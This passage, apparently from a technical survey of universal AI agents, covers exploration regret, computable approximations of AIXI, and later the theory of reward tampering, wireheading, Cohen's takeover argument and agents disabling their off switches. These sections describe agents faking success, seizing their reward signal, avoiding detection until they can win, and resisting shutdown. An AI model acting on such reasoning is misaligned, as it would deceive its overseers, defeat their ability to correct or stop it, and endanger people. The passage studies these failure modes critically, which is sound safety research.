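Much of the theory of exploration uses a stricter measure, regret, which is the total reward the agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the first step. Past losses count, so an agent can't erase its regret by falling into a trap. The usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

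In ergodic Markov decision processes, algorithms achieve this with explicit rates. Leike cites a bound that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

d · S · √(A · t)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the number of steps and d the diameter, which measures how many steps it takes on average to get from one state to another. With 100 states, four actions and a diameter of 20, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss per step is 4,000/√t. It falls below 0.1 after 1.6 billion steps. That is a pessimistic worst case, but it is a definite number, which asymptotic optimality never provides.

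If there is even one state that the agent can't leave, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In the three-candidate example, no policy can keep its regret low under both the good and the ruinous candidates, because an agent that never tries the new action loses 0.5 per step if the good candidate is true, and one that tries it loses 0.5 per step if the ruinous candidate is true.

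Leike and colleagues show that asymptotic optimality in mean implies that the average regret per step goes to zero if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is suitable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and regain almost all of the value, with the shortfall going to zero over time. Thompson sampling therefore also achieves vanishing average regret under these conditions. Recoverability is very demanding under geometric discounting because the horizon never grows, so recovery has to become faster as the agent ages. With weights such as e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly like √t, which leaves more and more time to recover.

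An algorithm that assumes it can recover from any mistake can fail badly when that assumption is false, because it has no reason to avoid irreversible ones, such as driving off a cliff. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* contrasts this with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve, which often causes only a small error when it is slightly wrong.

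Some safe exploration methods restrict the agent to actions that will probably let it return to its current state. Others let it practise in a simulator first. Both kinds need information about the danger from a source other than the agent's own trials. In the three-candidate example, the agent has no such information and can get it only from someone who already knows which actions are safe, such as a mentor who explores on its behalf.

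## Running the agent with finite computing power, with or without an environment model

An agent that uses AIXI's mixture needs more computation than any machine can supply, with or without a mentor. The mixture contains infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine which of them will run forever without producing the next percept.

A designer might settle for a program that gives a rough answer and keeps improving it. A function is limit computable if some program's successive answers converge to the right one, even if nobody can tell how close the current answer is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that a theory of the perfect agent must meet at least this standard to be useful to practical research, and prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit computable.

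One obstacle is that two actions can be equally good. Suppose that after a million rounds of refinement the program values action A at 0.61803 and action B at 0.61802. If the true values are equal, the order of the two estimates may keep changing, so that the program never settles on an action, although either would do. The program can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within some ε of the best.

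The other obstacle is that some programs stop producing percepts. The usual definition of value counts rewards up to step m, only in courses of events that are still running at that step, and then lets m grow. It therefore omits rewards that the agent collects before the percepts stop, and applying it requires knowing which courses run forever. Bellman's recursive equation adds each reward as it comes, so it doesn't require this knowledge. With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable agent that is within ε of optimal over an infinite horizon. Leike also constructed a limit-computable, weakly asymptotically optimal agent based on BayesExp.

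If the agent knows its environment and the environment is computable, a program can find an ε-optimal action in finite time. For AIXI's mixture, no program can do this under some choices of reference machine.

### AIXItl

A limit-computable agent has no deadline. In 2000 Hutter proposed an agent that does, now called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that need at most t units of computing time per step. These programs are complete policies, and each one reports an estimate of its own value along with its action. A bad program could win by reporting an enormous value, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overrate themselves. It works as follows:

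1. Before the first step, it searches all possible proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that pass.
2. At each step, it runs every remaining program for time t.
3. It takes the action of the program that reports the highest value.

By AIXI's measure of value, AIXItl does at least as well as any policy within the time and length limits that has a short proof that it never overestimates its own value. The guarantee doesn't cover policies without such a proof, however well they perform.

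*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a computing time per step of order 2^l · t, plus a set-up time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. With l = 100 bits (less than thirteen characters of text) and t = one microsecond, a single action would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2019) removes the length limit by writing the candidate environments in a language in which every program terminates. A computer can then calculate the value of each action to any precision. Ties would still be a problem, so Katayama randomises the last digits of the prior weights so that exact ties have probability zero. The agent still has to average over infinitely many programs.

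### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) developed the first approximation of AIXI that people could run, in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the two uncomputable parts of AIXI. It replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting, an algorithm for predicting sequences of bits, and the full expectimax calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates values from simulated futures.

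Context tree weighting considers only environments in which the last D bits of the history determine the probabilities of the next bit. Each candidate is a tree that specifies how far back to look, which can depend on what the most recent bits were. There are 458,330 such trees of depth 5 or less, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. The algorithm can still average over all of them exactly, because the trees share branches. At each branching point n, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the rule as

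P(n) = ½ · P(data at n, without looking further back) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1)

where n0 and n1 are the two branches for the next older bit. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, so the cost per step doesn't grow with the agent's age.

When D = 1, there are two trees, each with a prior weight of ½. One predicts without using any past bits, and the other uses the previous bit. After eight predicted bits of the string 01010101…, the second tree has given the data 70 times the probability that the first has, so its weight is 70/71, or about 98.6%. In general, a tree's prior weight is 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the length of its description in bits. This favours simplicity in the same way as AIXI's 2^(−K(ν)), but over a much smaller class of models. No tree in this class can compute the digits of π or use a signal that the agent saw more than D bits ago.

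To plan, the agent simulates a few hundred or a few thousand futures, drawing the percepts from its mixture. It tries the more promising actions more often and averages the total rewards. During each simulation it updates the trees as if the imagined percepts were real, then undoes the updates. The plan can therefore include the value of information, as Bayes-optimal planning should, but only if the information increases reward within the search horizon, which was two to twelve steps. Veness and colleagues compensated by forcing random actions, at first in at least 90% of steps, which is very different from the exploration in the theory.

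The agent was tested on eight small tasks and a version of Pacman without being told the rules. In the tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the gold door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the gold door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The expected reward for opening the indicated door is −6.5 after one listen and about 6.7 after two listens that agree, so the agent has to learn to listen more than once before opening a door. In the extended version, it can listen only while seated and must stand up before opening a door.

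The table shows how much experience and search time the agent needed for near-optimal play. The last column shows results with the tree search replaced by a simpler method that tries each possible first action and then continues at random.

| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Reward per step | With simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
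| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent did at least as well on every task as the two older general-purpose learners in the comparison. But the tree search made a large difference only in the extended tiger task, and Veness and colleagues suspect that the other tasks depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning. The agent also used a lot of experience for such simple games. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and noughts and crosses took half a million steps against an opponent who moved at random.

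Pacman was much harder. It had about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

Later work mostly enlarged the class of environments. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) lets the trees use logical statements about the history instead of raw bits, and tests the agent on controlling an epidemic in a contact network. The paper still describes finding a good practical approximation of AIXI as an open problem. Its agent's set of statements is fixed at the start, whereas *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) allows new statements to be added while the agent runs.

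### AIQI: predicting returns directly

All these agents are model-based, meaning they predict percepts and use the predictions to choose actions. A model-free agent instead learns directly how good its actions are. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, but according to Kim and Lee, every universal agent with an optimality proof was model-based until they introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction).

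AIQI predicts its own return, cut off after H steps and rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. With γ = 0.5, H = 3 and M = 10, the rewards 1, 0, 1 give 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, which AIQI records as 0.6. Rounding leaves finitely many possible returns, so predicting the next one is like predicting the next symbol in a sequence.

Each return is complete only H steps after it begins. If H is 66, the latest complete return at step 100 is the one that began at step 34. AIQI therefore writes returns into its history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H, and keeps N predictors that take turns. The predictor in use at step t has the returns from steps t − N, t − 2N and so on, which are all complete by then. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about the next return, given the history and the action.

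To act, AIQI does the following:

1. For each action, it asks the current predictor for the probability of every possible return.
2. It averages these returns. If an action leads to 0.6 with probability 0.8 and to 0.1 with probability 0.2, its estimated value is 0.5.
3. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability τ it picks an action at random.

AIQI predicts the return it would get from taking an action and then continuing to behave as it currently does, including its mistakes. It never searches through possible futures. Because it keeps choosing the action with the highest predicted return, its behaviour improves, and the predicted returns rise as a result.

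Kim and Lee prove that this process gets within any chosen ε of the optimal value and stays there, with probability 1, given suitable settings and one condition on the hypotheses. The main step concerns how much AIQI could gain by changing only its next action. If this gain is never more than δ, the gap to the best possible policy is at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

or 0.1 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The random actions matter here because they give every short sequence of actions some probability, so AIQI's predictions also become accurate for courses of action that it rarely takes. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to act at random once in 1,000 steps, with M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104.

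With the same settings, AIQI also ends up within ε of the best value under the mixture ξ, the value that AIXI maximises. If several AIQI agents interact and each meets the condition, they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which none could gain more than ε by changing its policy. The fixed exploration rate has the drawback described in the previous section. In the three-candidate example, an AIQI agent with τ = 0.001 has a more than 99% chance of trying the possibly ruinous action within 10,000 steps.

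### The grain of truth

The hypotheses must include the true distribution of AIQI's own returns, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. AIXI needs a similar condition for the environment, but AIQI's is harder to meet because its returns depend on its own later actions. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. The environment is trivial, but the return after pulling the first lever depends on how often AIQI will pull it later. That depends on AIQI's predictions, which come from the same mixture of hypotheses that must include the true distribution.

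A mixture of all computable predictors may not include a predictor for an agent that uses the whole mixture, because that agent may not be computable. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can consult about the behaviour of other programs, including ones that consult the same device. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that limit-computable constructions of this kind exist, so the requirement that the mixture include such a predictor is consistent. But a replacement for the mixture that runs on a real computer isn't guaranteed to meet this requirement.

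### Learning from someone else's record

AIXI has an advantage over AIQI when the experience comes from another agent. A policy is self-optimising if, after watching some other policy act for long enough, it could take over and perform optimally. If any policy can do this in a given class of environments, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks this property, using a task in which the agent earns 1 if it chooses action 1 throughout an episode. If it starts with action 1 but later chooses another action, it earns nothing. If it starts with any other action, it earns a guaranteed reward of, say, 0.3.

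Suppose the record comes from a clumsy player who completes the run only 15% of the time after starting with action 1. In that record, starting with action 1 yields 0.15 on average and any other start yields 0.3. AIQI learns these averages correctly, so it avoids action 1 when it takes over. An agent with an environment model can learn the rule from the same record and play the perfect run, even though it has seldom seen one. A designer who wants an agent to learn from a mentor's records should therefore be wary of AIQI unless the mentor is already good.

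### AIQI on small tasks

Kim and Lee also built a version of AIQI that predicts returns with context tree weighting, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs per task, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, because it doesn't run a tree search before each action. But AIQI took 100,000 steps per run, while MC-AIXI-CTW took only 10,000 and ran as few as 40 simulations per action in the grid. Given orders of magnitude more computation, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play on these tasks. The experiment is good evidence that AIQI needs less computation per action, but it doesn't show that AIQI learns more from each step, which would matter more for a robot or a medical trial. The tested version also set N equal to H, although the proof requires a larger N.

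### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, from *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023), falls between the two designs. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It values an action by assuming that it takes that action now and then behaves as the policy mixture predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

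| Agent | What it predicts | What its hypotheses must include |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | The true environment |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions | The true environment and its own policy |
| AIQI | Its own returns | The true distribution of its own returns |

Catt and colleagues published a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but Kim and Lee consider some of the proof's assumptions unjustified. They add random exploration at a fixed rate to Self-AIXI and prove, without those assumptions, that the modified agent gets within ε of optimal. The modified agent still needs its own policy to be among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Self-AIXI models itself but doesn't treat itself as part of the environment.

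### What happens to the uncertainty

AIQI can be close to optimal in general environments without ever predicting an observation, but it still has to deal with uncertainty about the environment. In the safe-or-untried example, the safe reward is 0.5, and we can set γ to 0.9 and ignore rounding and random exploration. If AIQI expects to stick with whichever action proves better, its return after trying the new action is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.45 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.615. A Bayes-optimal agent calculates the same value by applying the weights of 0.3 and 0.7 to environments instead of returns.

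These predictions also include beliefs about the agent's own behaviour. If AIQI expected to choose at random after the first step, it would value trying the new action at 0.39 and playing safe at 0.41, so it would play safe. A designer can separate AIXI's beliefs about the world from its plans, but a low estimate in AIQI doesn't alone show whether the action is bad or the agent expects to follow it up badly.

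Deep reinforcement learning uses both approaches. The game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero combine search with a neural network that learns from the search results, and Catt and colleagues present Self-AIXI as an idealised relative of such systems. AIQI is closer to methods that estimate returns from experience, and Kim and Lee hope it will help explain how these methods work when the predictor is a large sequence model. The reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models in 2025 and 2026 is typically model-free too, in that the algorithm makes highly scored answers more likely without predicting what will follow them. But these language models have already learned to predict text, and in doing so have learned a good deal about how people and graders respond, so model-free training can still produce an agent with a model of its environment. The optimality theorems don't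 cover such networks, which at best approximate Bayesian prediction and aren't guaranteed to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition.

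## Predicting what the agent will do to its reward signal

Almost every agent described so far prefers whatever leads to more reward, wherever that reward comes from. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what such an agent would do if it could rewrite its own percepts.

The delusion box is a hypothetical device that sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program d. The environment returns a percept, the box applies d to it, and the agent receives d(percept). At first d changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any program, including one that turns every reward into 1. The box stands for any way a real agent might find to alter its own percepts, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

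Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but maximise different things.

The reward-maximising agent adds up the rewards it receives over a fixed number of future steps, so it programs the box to output 1 every time. Suppose it gives probability p to having a working box and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p)·1, because no environment pays more than 1. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when

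p > 1/(2 − r̄)

which is 83% for r̄ = 0.8. It may start much earlier, because the bound assumes that an agent that is wrong about the box earns nothing, when in fact it could go back to work.

The goal-seeking agent receives a single reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. Suppose the agent could fake success with three percepts, with probability p that this works, while real success takes ten steps. Faking is then worth p/8 and real success is worth 1/1,024, so the agent fakes success if p exceeds 1/128.

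The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next percept, so it uses the box to replace the real percepts with a trivial sequence, such as endless zeros. It discovers the box early because the candidate environments that contain a box together have more weight than the true environment. The agent therefore makes fewer errors before it is convinced that the box exists than it would before learning how the outside world works.

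The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can within its horizon. It can't use percepts that it wrote itself to distinguish between environments that all contain a box, so it learns more from real percepts. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that won't use the box constantly.

The reward-maximising agent needs to falsify only its reward. It can leave its observations intact, so it is as capable after using the box as it was before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world accurately.

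Ring and Orseau argue for most of this rather than prove it, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box. One scenario in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, shows the same behaviour, but its designers built in the shortcut. Neither source explains why an agent that has only ever done its job would look for a shortcut.

### Tampering with the program or with its inputs

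Reward tampering occurs when an agent increases its reward by interfering with what produces or transmits it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the information that this program receives. It illustrates both with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, where the designers want diamonds in a goal area.

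In one version, two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object adds 1 to the reward or subtracts 1. The settings wrongly favour rocks at first, and the user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip each setting by stepping on it. It gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

In the other version, the agent can't change the program, but the program's only input is the four squares in the agent's view. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then going to the goal area.

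These results are conditional, because a standard agent has a reason to tamper with its reward signal only if it can and if tampering raises the reward it observes. It has no reason to tamper if the reward program already gives the maximum reward everywhere, and less reason if it and the program use the same camera, since covering the lens would also block the agent's own view.

Reward channels can be open to interference. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres by pressing a button forgot to eat and sleep. But the experimenters had given the rats the button, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an agent would look for one.

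Many writers call tampering wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes it as a special case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways. If an agent exploits a badly written reward, the designer can write a better one, but that doesn't help if the agent controls the measurement. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose changing the agent so that it treats rewards as evidence about what to value.

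### Two explanations for the same rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would look for ways to intervene in how its reward is provided, without being prompted to. Cohen explains the reasoning at length in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

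The example starts by assuming away the problem of specifying a good reward. Suppose we own a magic box whose display always shows, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. We point a camera at the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two hypotheses then explain everything the agent has seen:

- The world hypothesis: the reward is the number on the display, which tracks the state of the world.
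- The signal hypothesis: the reward is whatever number the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. As long as nothing comes between the display and the camera, the two models predict the same reward at every step. As with the cleaning robot and its reward button, neither more experience of the same kind nor a more accurate display helps the agent choose between them.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The designer, who knows the wiring, can foresee that the camera will read the paper and the agent will receive 1, which refutes the world hypothesis. The experiment can't refute the other hypothesis. If an operator notices the paper and types in a 0, the agent learns only that the signal also depends on a keyboard. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that what satisfied people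 was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

### The six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions about the agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. Its prior doesn't strongly favour the world hypothesis over the signal hypothesis.
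4. Testing which of the two is right costs little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some plan would let it secure the signal against everyone who might interfere.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will test its reward signal and then take control of it, and the last two imply that this would be dangerous.

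The first assumption is hard to deny for a very capable agent. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says that if people can think of where reward might come from, a very advanced agent should too. The second assumption describes ordinary Bayes-optimal planning, although Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that violates it.

The first half of the argument depends mostly on assumption 3, because equally competent agents can assign very different prior probabilities to the signal hypothesis. The second half depends mostly on assumption 5. Cohen similarly lists as critical that the agent considers it possible that reward comes from something close to its own sensors, and that it has some scheme available for gaining power.

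### When a test is worthwhile

How strongly the prior would have to favour the world hypothesis depends on what the agent could gain from a test. Suppose ordinary work yields a reward of 0.8 per step under both hypotheses. Interfering with the signal yields 1 per step if the signal hypothesis is true and 0 if the world hypothesis is true. The agent has 100 steps left, doesn't discount, and gives the signal hypothesis a weight of w.

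Working throughout yields 80. If the agent interferes on the first step, the result shows which hypothesis is true. Under the signal hypothesis it carries on interfering and collects 100. Under the world hypothesis it loses one step's pay and returns to work, which yields 99 × 0.8 = 79.2. The expected total is

100w + 79.2(1 − w) = 79.2 + 20.8w

This exceeds 80 when w is above 0.8/20.8, or about 4%. At w = 10%, the test yields 81.3 on average. The agent assigns a low probability to success but makes the attempt anyway because failure would reduce its reward so little.

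With m steps left, a test is worthwhile when the odds for the signal hypothesis, w/(1 − w), are better than 4/m. The threshold for w is 44% with five steps left and 0.4% with a thousand. Cohen says that an agent clearly shouldn't bother to test if it considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. By the formula, the same agent should test if it has more than four billion steps left, which is about 127 years at one step per second.

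The threshold also rises with the reward for ordinary work. If that reward were 0.99 per step, the threshold at 100 steps would be about 50%, because the agent would have little left to gain.

The result changes a great deal if a failed test has lasting consequences. The table keeps the 100 steps and the pay of 0.8.

| If the world hypothesis is true, the test costs | Weight needed for a test | Expected total at w = 10% (work alone: 80) |
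|---|---|---|
| One step's pay | 3.8% | 81.3 |
| One step's pay and ten further steps without reward | 31% | 74.1 |
| All reward, permanently | 80% | 10 |

People could also respond in the same way whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose they notice the first test with probability q and then cut off the reward permanently. At w = 10%, the agent tests only if q is below 1.6%. Even an agent certain of the signal hypothesis would leave the signal alone if q were above about 20%. Reliable supervision is therefore a strong deterrent in this model, but its effect depends on the agent's estimate of q, so the agent would still have reason to run a test that it expected nobody to notice.

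A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will try interfering with its reward signal even if it doesn't expect to gain reward by doing so, because it keeps trying every computable plan that remains open to it.

### From a secure signal to competition for resources

After a successful test, the agent receives the maximum reward of 1 on every step, so it can improve only by making the supply of reward more secure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward won't be inclined to stop.

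The Oxford account describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. It glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and might then eliminate any real person who could remove the photograph. A comet could also threaten the camera. In the interview, Cohen says that an agent that can raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ will do so. Over a million steps, a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything reduces expected reward by one unit. Cutting the risk to a tenth recovers 0.9 units, more than the agent used to get from a step of ordinary work.

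The reward sum doesn't set a point at which the signal is secure enough, so the agent can always use more energy on what Cohen calls an "ever-more-secure fortress". People need some of that energy to grow food. A penalty for energy use wouldn't help if it reached the agent through the same signal, because the agent would already control that signal.

The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't simply overwrite the memory that holds its reward, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that this would work only until somebody noticed and shut the machine down. A plan for long-term reward would have to include keeping people away from the machine. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already described an agent that takes over the world, neutralises every intelligent threat and then sets its own reward to the maximum.

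Other AI systems may not provide much protection. If they also maximise reward and satisfy the first four assumptions, a more advanced agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Cohen expects two equally powerful agents to cooperate too, since both would benefit from a defence against comets. Giving them directly opposed goals might restrain them for a while, but he thinks this would stop working as soon as one gained an advantage.

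This part of the argument is more speculative than the calculation. It applies only to an agent that plans over a very long period and has a workable route to power. Cohen doesn't expect an agent that maximises only its next few rewards to behave this way.

### How far the prior can favour the intended reading

Cohen accepts that assumption 3 fails for some agents. A chess program can explain its rewards by the rule that winning earns reward. The signal hypothesis is far more complicated because it would have to describe a planet with a computer on it that simulates the game. Under AIXI's prior, if describing the planet took only 100 extra bits, a test would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than 5 × 10³⁰ steps left. It is also unclear how chess moves could test anything outside the game.

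Cohen replies that this protection disappears when an agent does economically valuable tasks in the real world, because those tasks already require a detailed model of computers and cameras. Once the agent has that model, adding that the reward is what a particular camera sees takes little extra description.

The interviewers suggested showing the agent some false numbers during training and telling it to disregard them. For example, an operator could hold paper in front of the camera and press a button that marks the reward as invalid. Cohen points out that a slightly longer signal hypothesis would still fit, in which the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. But each such exception makes the signal hypothesis more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether designers could add enough of them.

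In the simple model above, the signal hypothesis has to be only about 5 bits longer than the world hypothesis to prevent a test with 100 steps left, 18 bits longer with a million, and 28 with a billion. Each doubling of the horizon raises the required difference by only one bit. This makes assumption 3 look less secure than Cohen's presentation suggests.

But the difference in length could just as well favour the other hypothesis. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) contrasts the hypothesis that the reward is the number somebody enters at a certain keyboard with the hypothesis that it is how satisfied the operators are. Satisfaction may well take more bits to describe than a keyboard. Nobody can measure these lengths for a real system, and they depend on the choice of reference machine. So the assumption is plausible for an agent with a broad model of the world,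 but far from established.

### Costly tests and early shutdown

To make every test time-consuming, a designer would have to rule out all quick tests, including ones that no person has thought of. If the agent could run a test in a hundredth of a step, the threshold in the 100-step example would fall from 4% to about 0.04%. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent would probably find a quick test, unless its actions are as limited as chess moves or its horizon is so short that any test takes up much of it.

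People might also stop the agent early. Cohen agrees that they would switch off an agent they caught interfering, and he thinks a capable planner would therefore avoid attempting anything visible until it could win. He doubts that the argument applies to moderately advanced agents, since their takeover attempts would probably end in shutdown.

This reply defends the argument but makes it harder to test. If weaker agents leave their signals alone because they expect to be caught, their good behaviour is poor evidence about stronger agents and can hardly count against the prediction. The case for the last two assumptions must then rest almost entirely on theory.

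*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the AI would win. Ismail proves that no AI can be superhuman if people can read its source code, always choose the best reply to its strategy, and keep it from predicting their own choices. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop, and the total payoff grows as long as they continue. An AI that stops immediately does worse than ordinary people, who usually continue for a while. If the AI tends to continue, a person who knows its strategy can choose the best moment to stop and get a higher payoff than the AI.

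The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because Ismail calls an AI superhuman only if there is no game in which people can outperform it. An AI that lost to people at the centipede game wouldn't count as superhuman, even if it could beat them in a contest over power stations. People would also have to calculate the best reply to a strategy that may be far too complicated for them. At most, the result suggests that access to an agent's code could give people an advantage that assumption 6 leaves out.

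### Agents that training has shaped

All of this concerns an agent that plans to maximise reward, but a trained system may not be one. In the post *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater". When a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computation led the robot to do it, and that computation was probably about rubbish and bins.

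Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must use the score to find out what counts as success, so it treats an observation it can interfere with as evidence about its goal. He also doubts that a system could become far better than any person at collecting reward without trying to collect it. He grants that narrow training might produce a system that cares only about its task, which he counts as a case where assumption 3 fails.

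Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that keep learning from reward while they work. An agent that receives no reward after training can't run the test, because the two hypotheses then make the same predictions about everything it can observe. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings, which would give developers a reason to keep supplying the reward.

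## Predicting how the agent treats shutdown, death and its own hardware

An agent that controls its reward signal still loses the reward if somebody switches it off. How hard it tries to prevent this depends on the value it assigns to being off. For AIXI, that value follows from a technical detail of its predictions.

Recall that some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing percepts. Suppose a program with a weight of 0.9 will answer the next action with a percept, and another with a weight of 0.1 will run forever without answering. The probabilities of all possible percepts then add up to only 0.9. A distribution that can fall short of one in this way is a semimeasure. The missing part is

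L(h, a) = 1 − the sum, over all percepts e, of ξ(e | h, a)

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets L as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die on this step, where dying means receiving no more percepts and therefore taking no more actions.

Dying in this sense is provably equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. The proof adds a death percept with a reward of 0 and assigns it the probability missing from the other percepts. This adds only zeros to the reward sum, so every policy keeps the same value. An agent can therefore take its death into account without being programmed with a concept of death.

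Death has a value of 0, and whether that is a bad outcome for the agent depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and always has some action with a value other than 0. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

The same arithmetic applies to an off switch. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 expects a reward of 0.8 per step but has a 10% chance of being switched off permanently on the next step. It can spend that step disabling the switch, which gives no reward but removes the risk. Disabling the switch is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 and carrying on is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent disables it. If every reward is lower by 1, disabling the switch is worth −0.208 and carrying on is worth −0.18, so the agent leaves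 the switch alone. It would press the switch itself if it could, because being off is still worth 0.

The agent loses no reward from a temporary shutdown if somebody turns it back on in the same situation. Time in the theory consists of cycles of action and percept, so a pause between two cycles does not count.

### Shifting the rewards

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t).

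Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 gets the reward at step t only if it has survived t times, which has probability 2^(−t). Its value is therefore

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

so the safe action is better. If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always choosing action 1 is now worth −2 × 1 = −2, and always choosing action 2 is worth −1 × 1/3 = −1/3. The dangerous action has become the better one.

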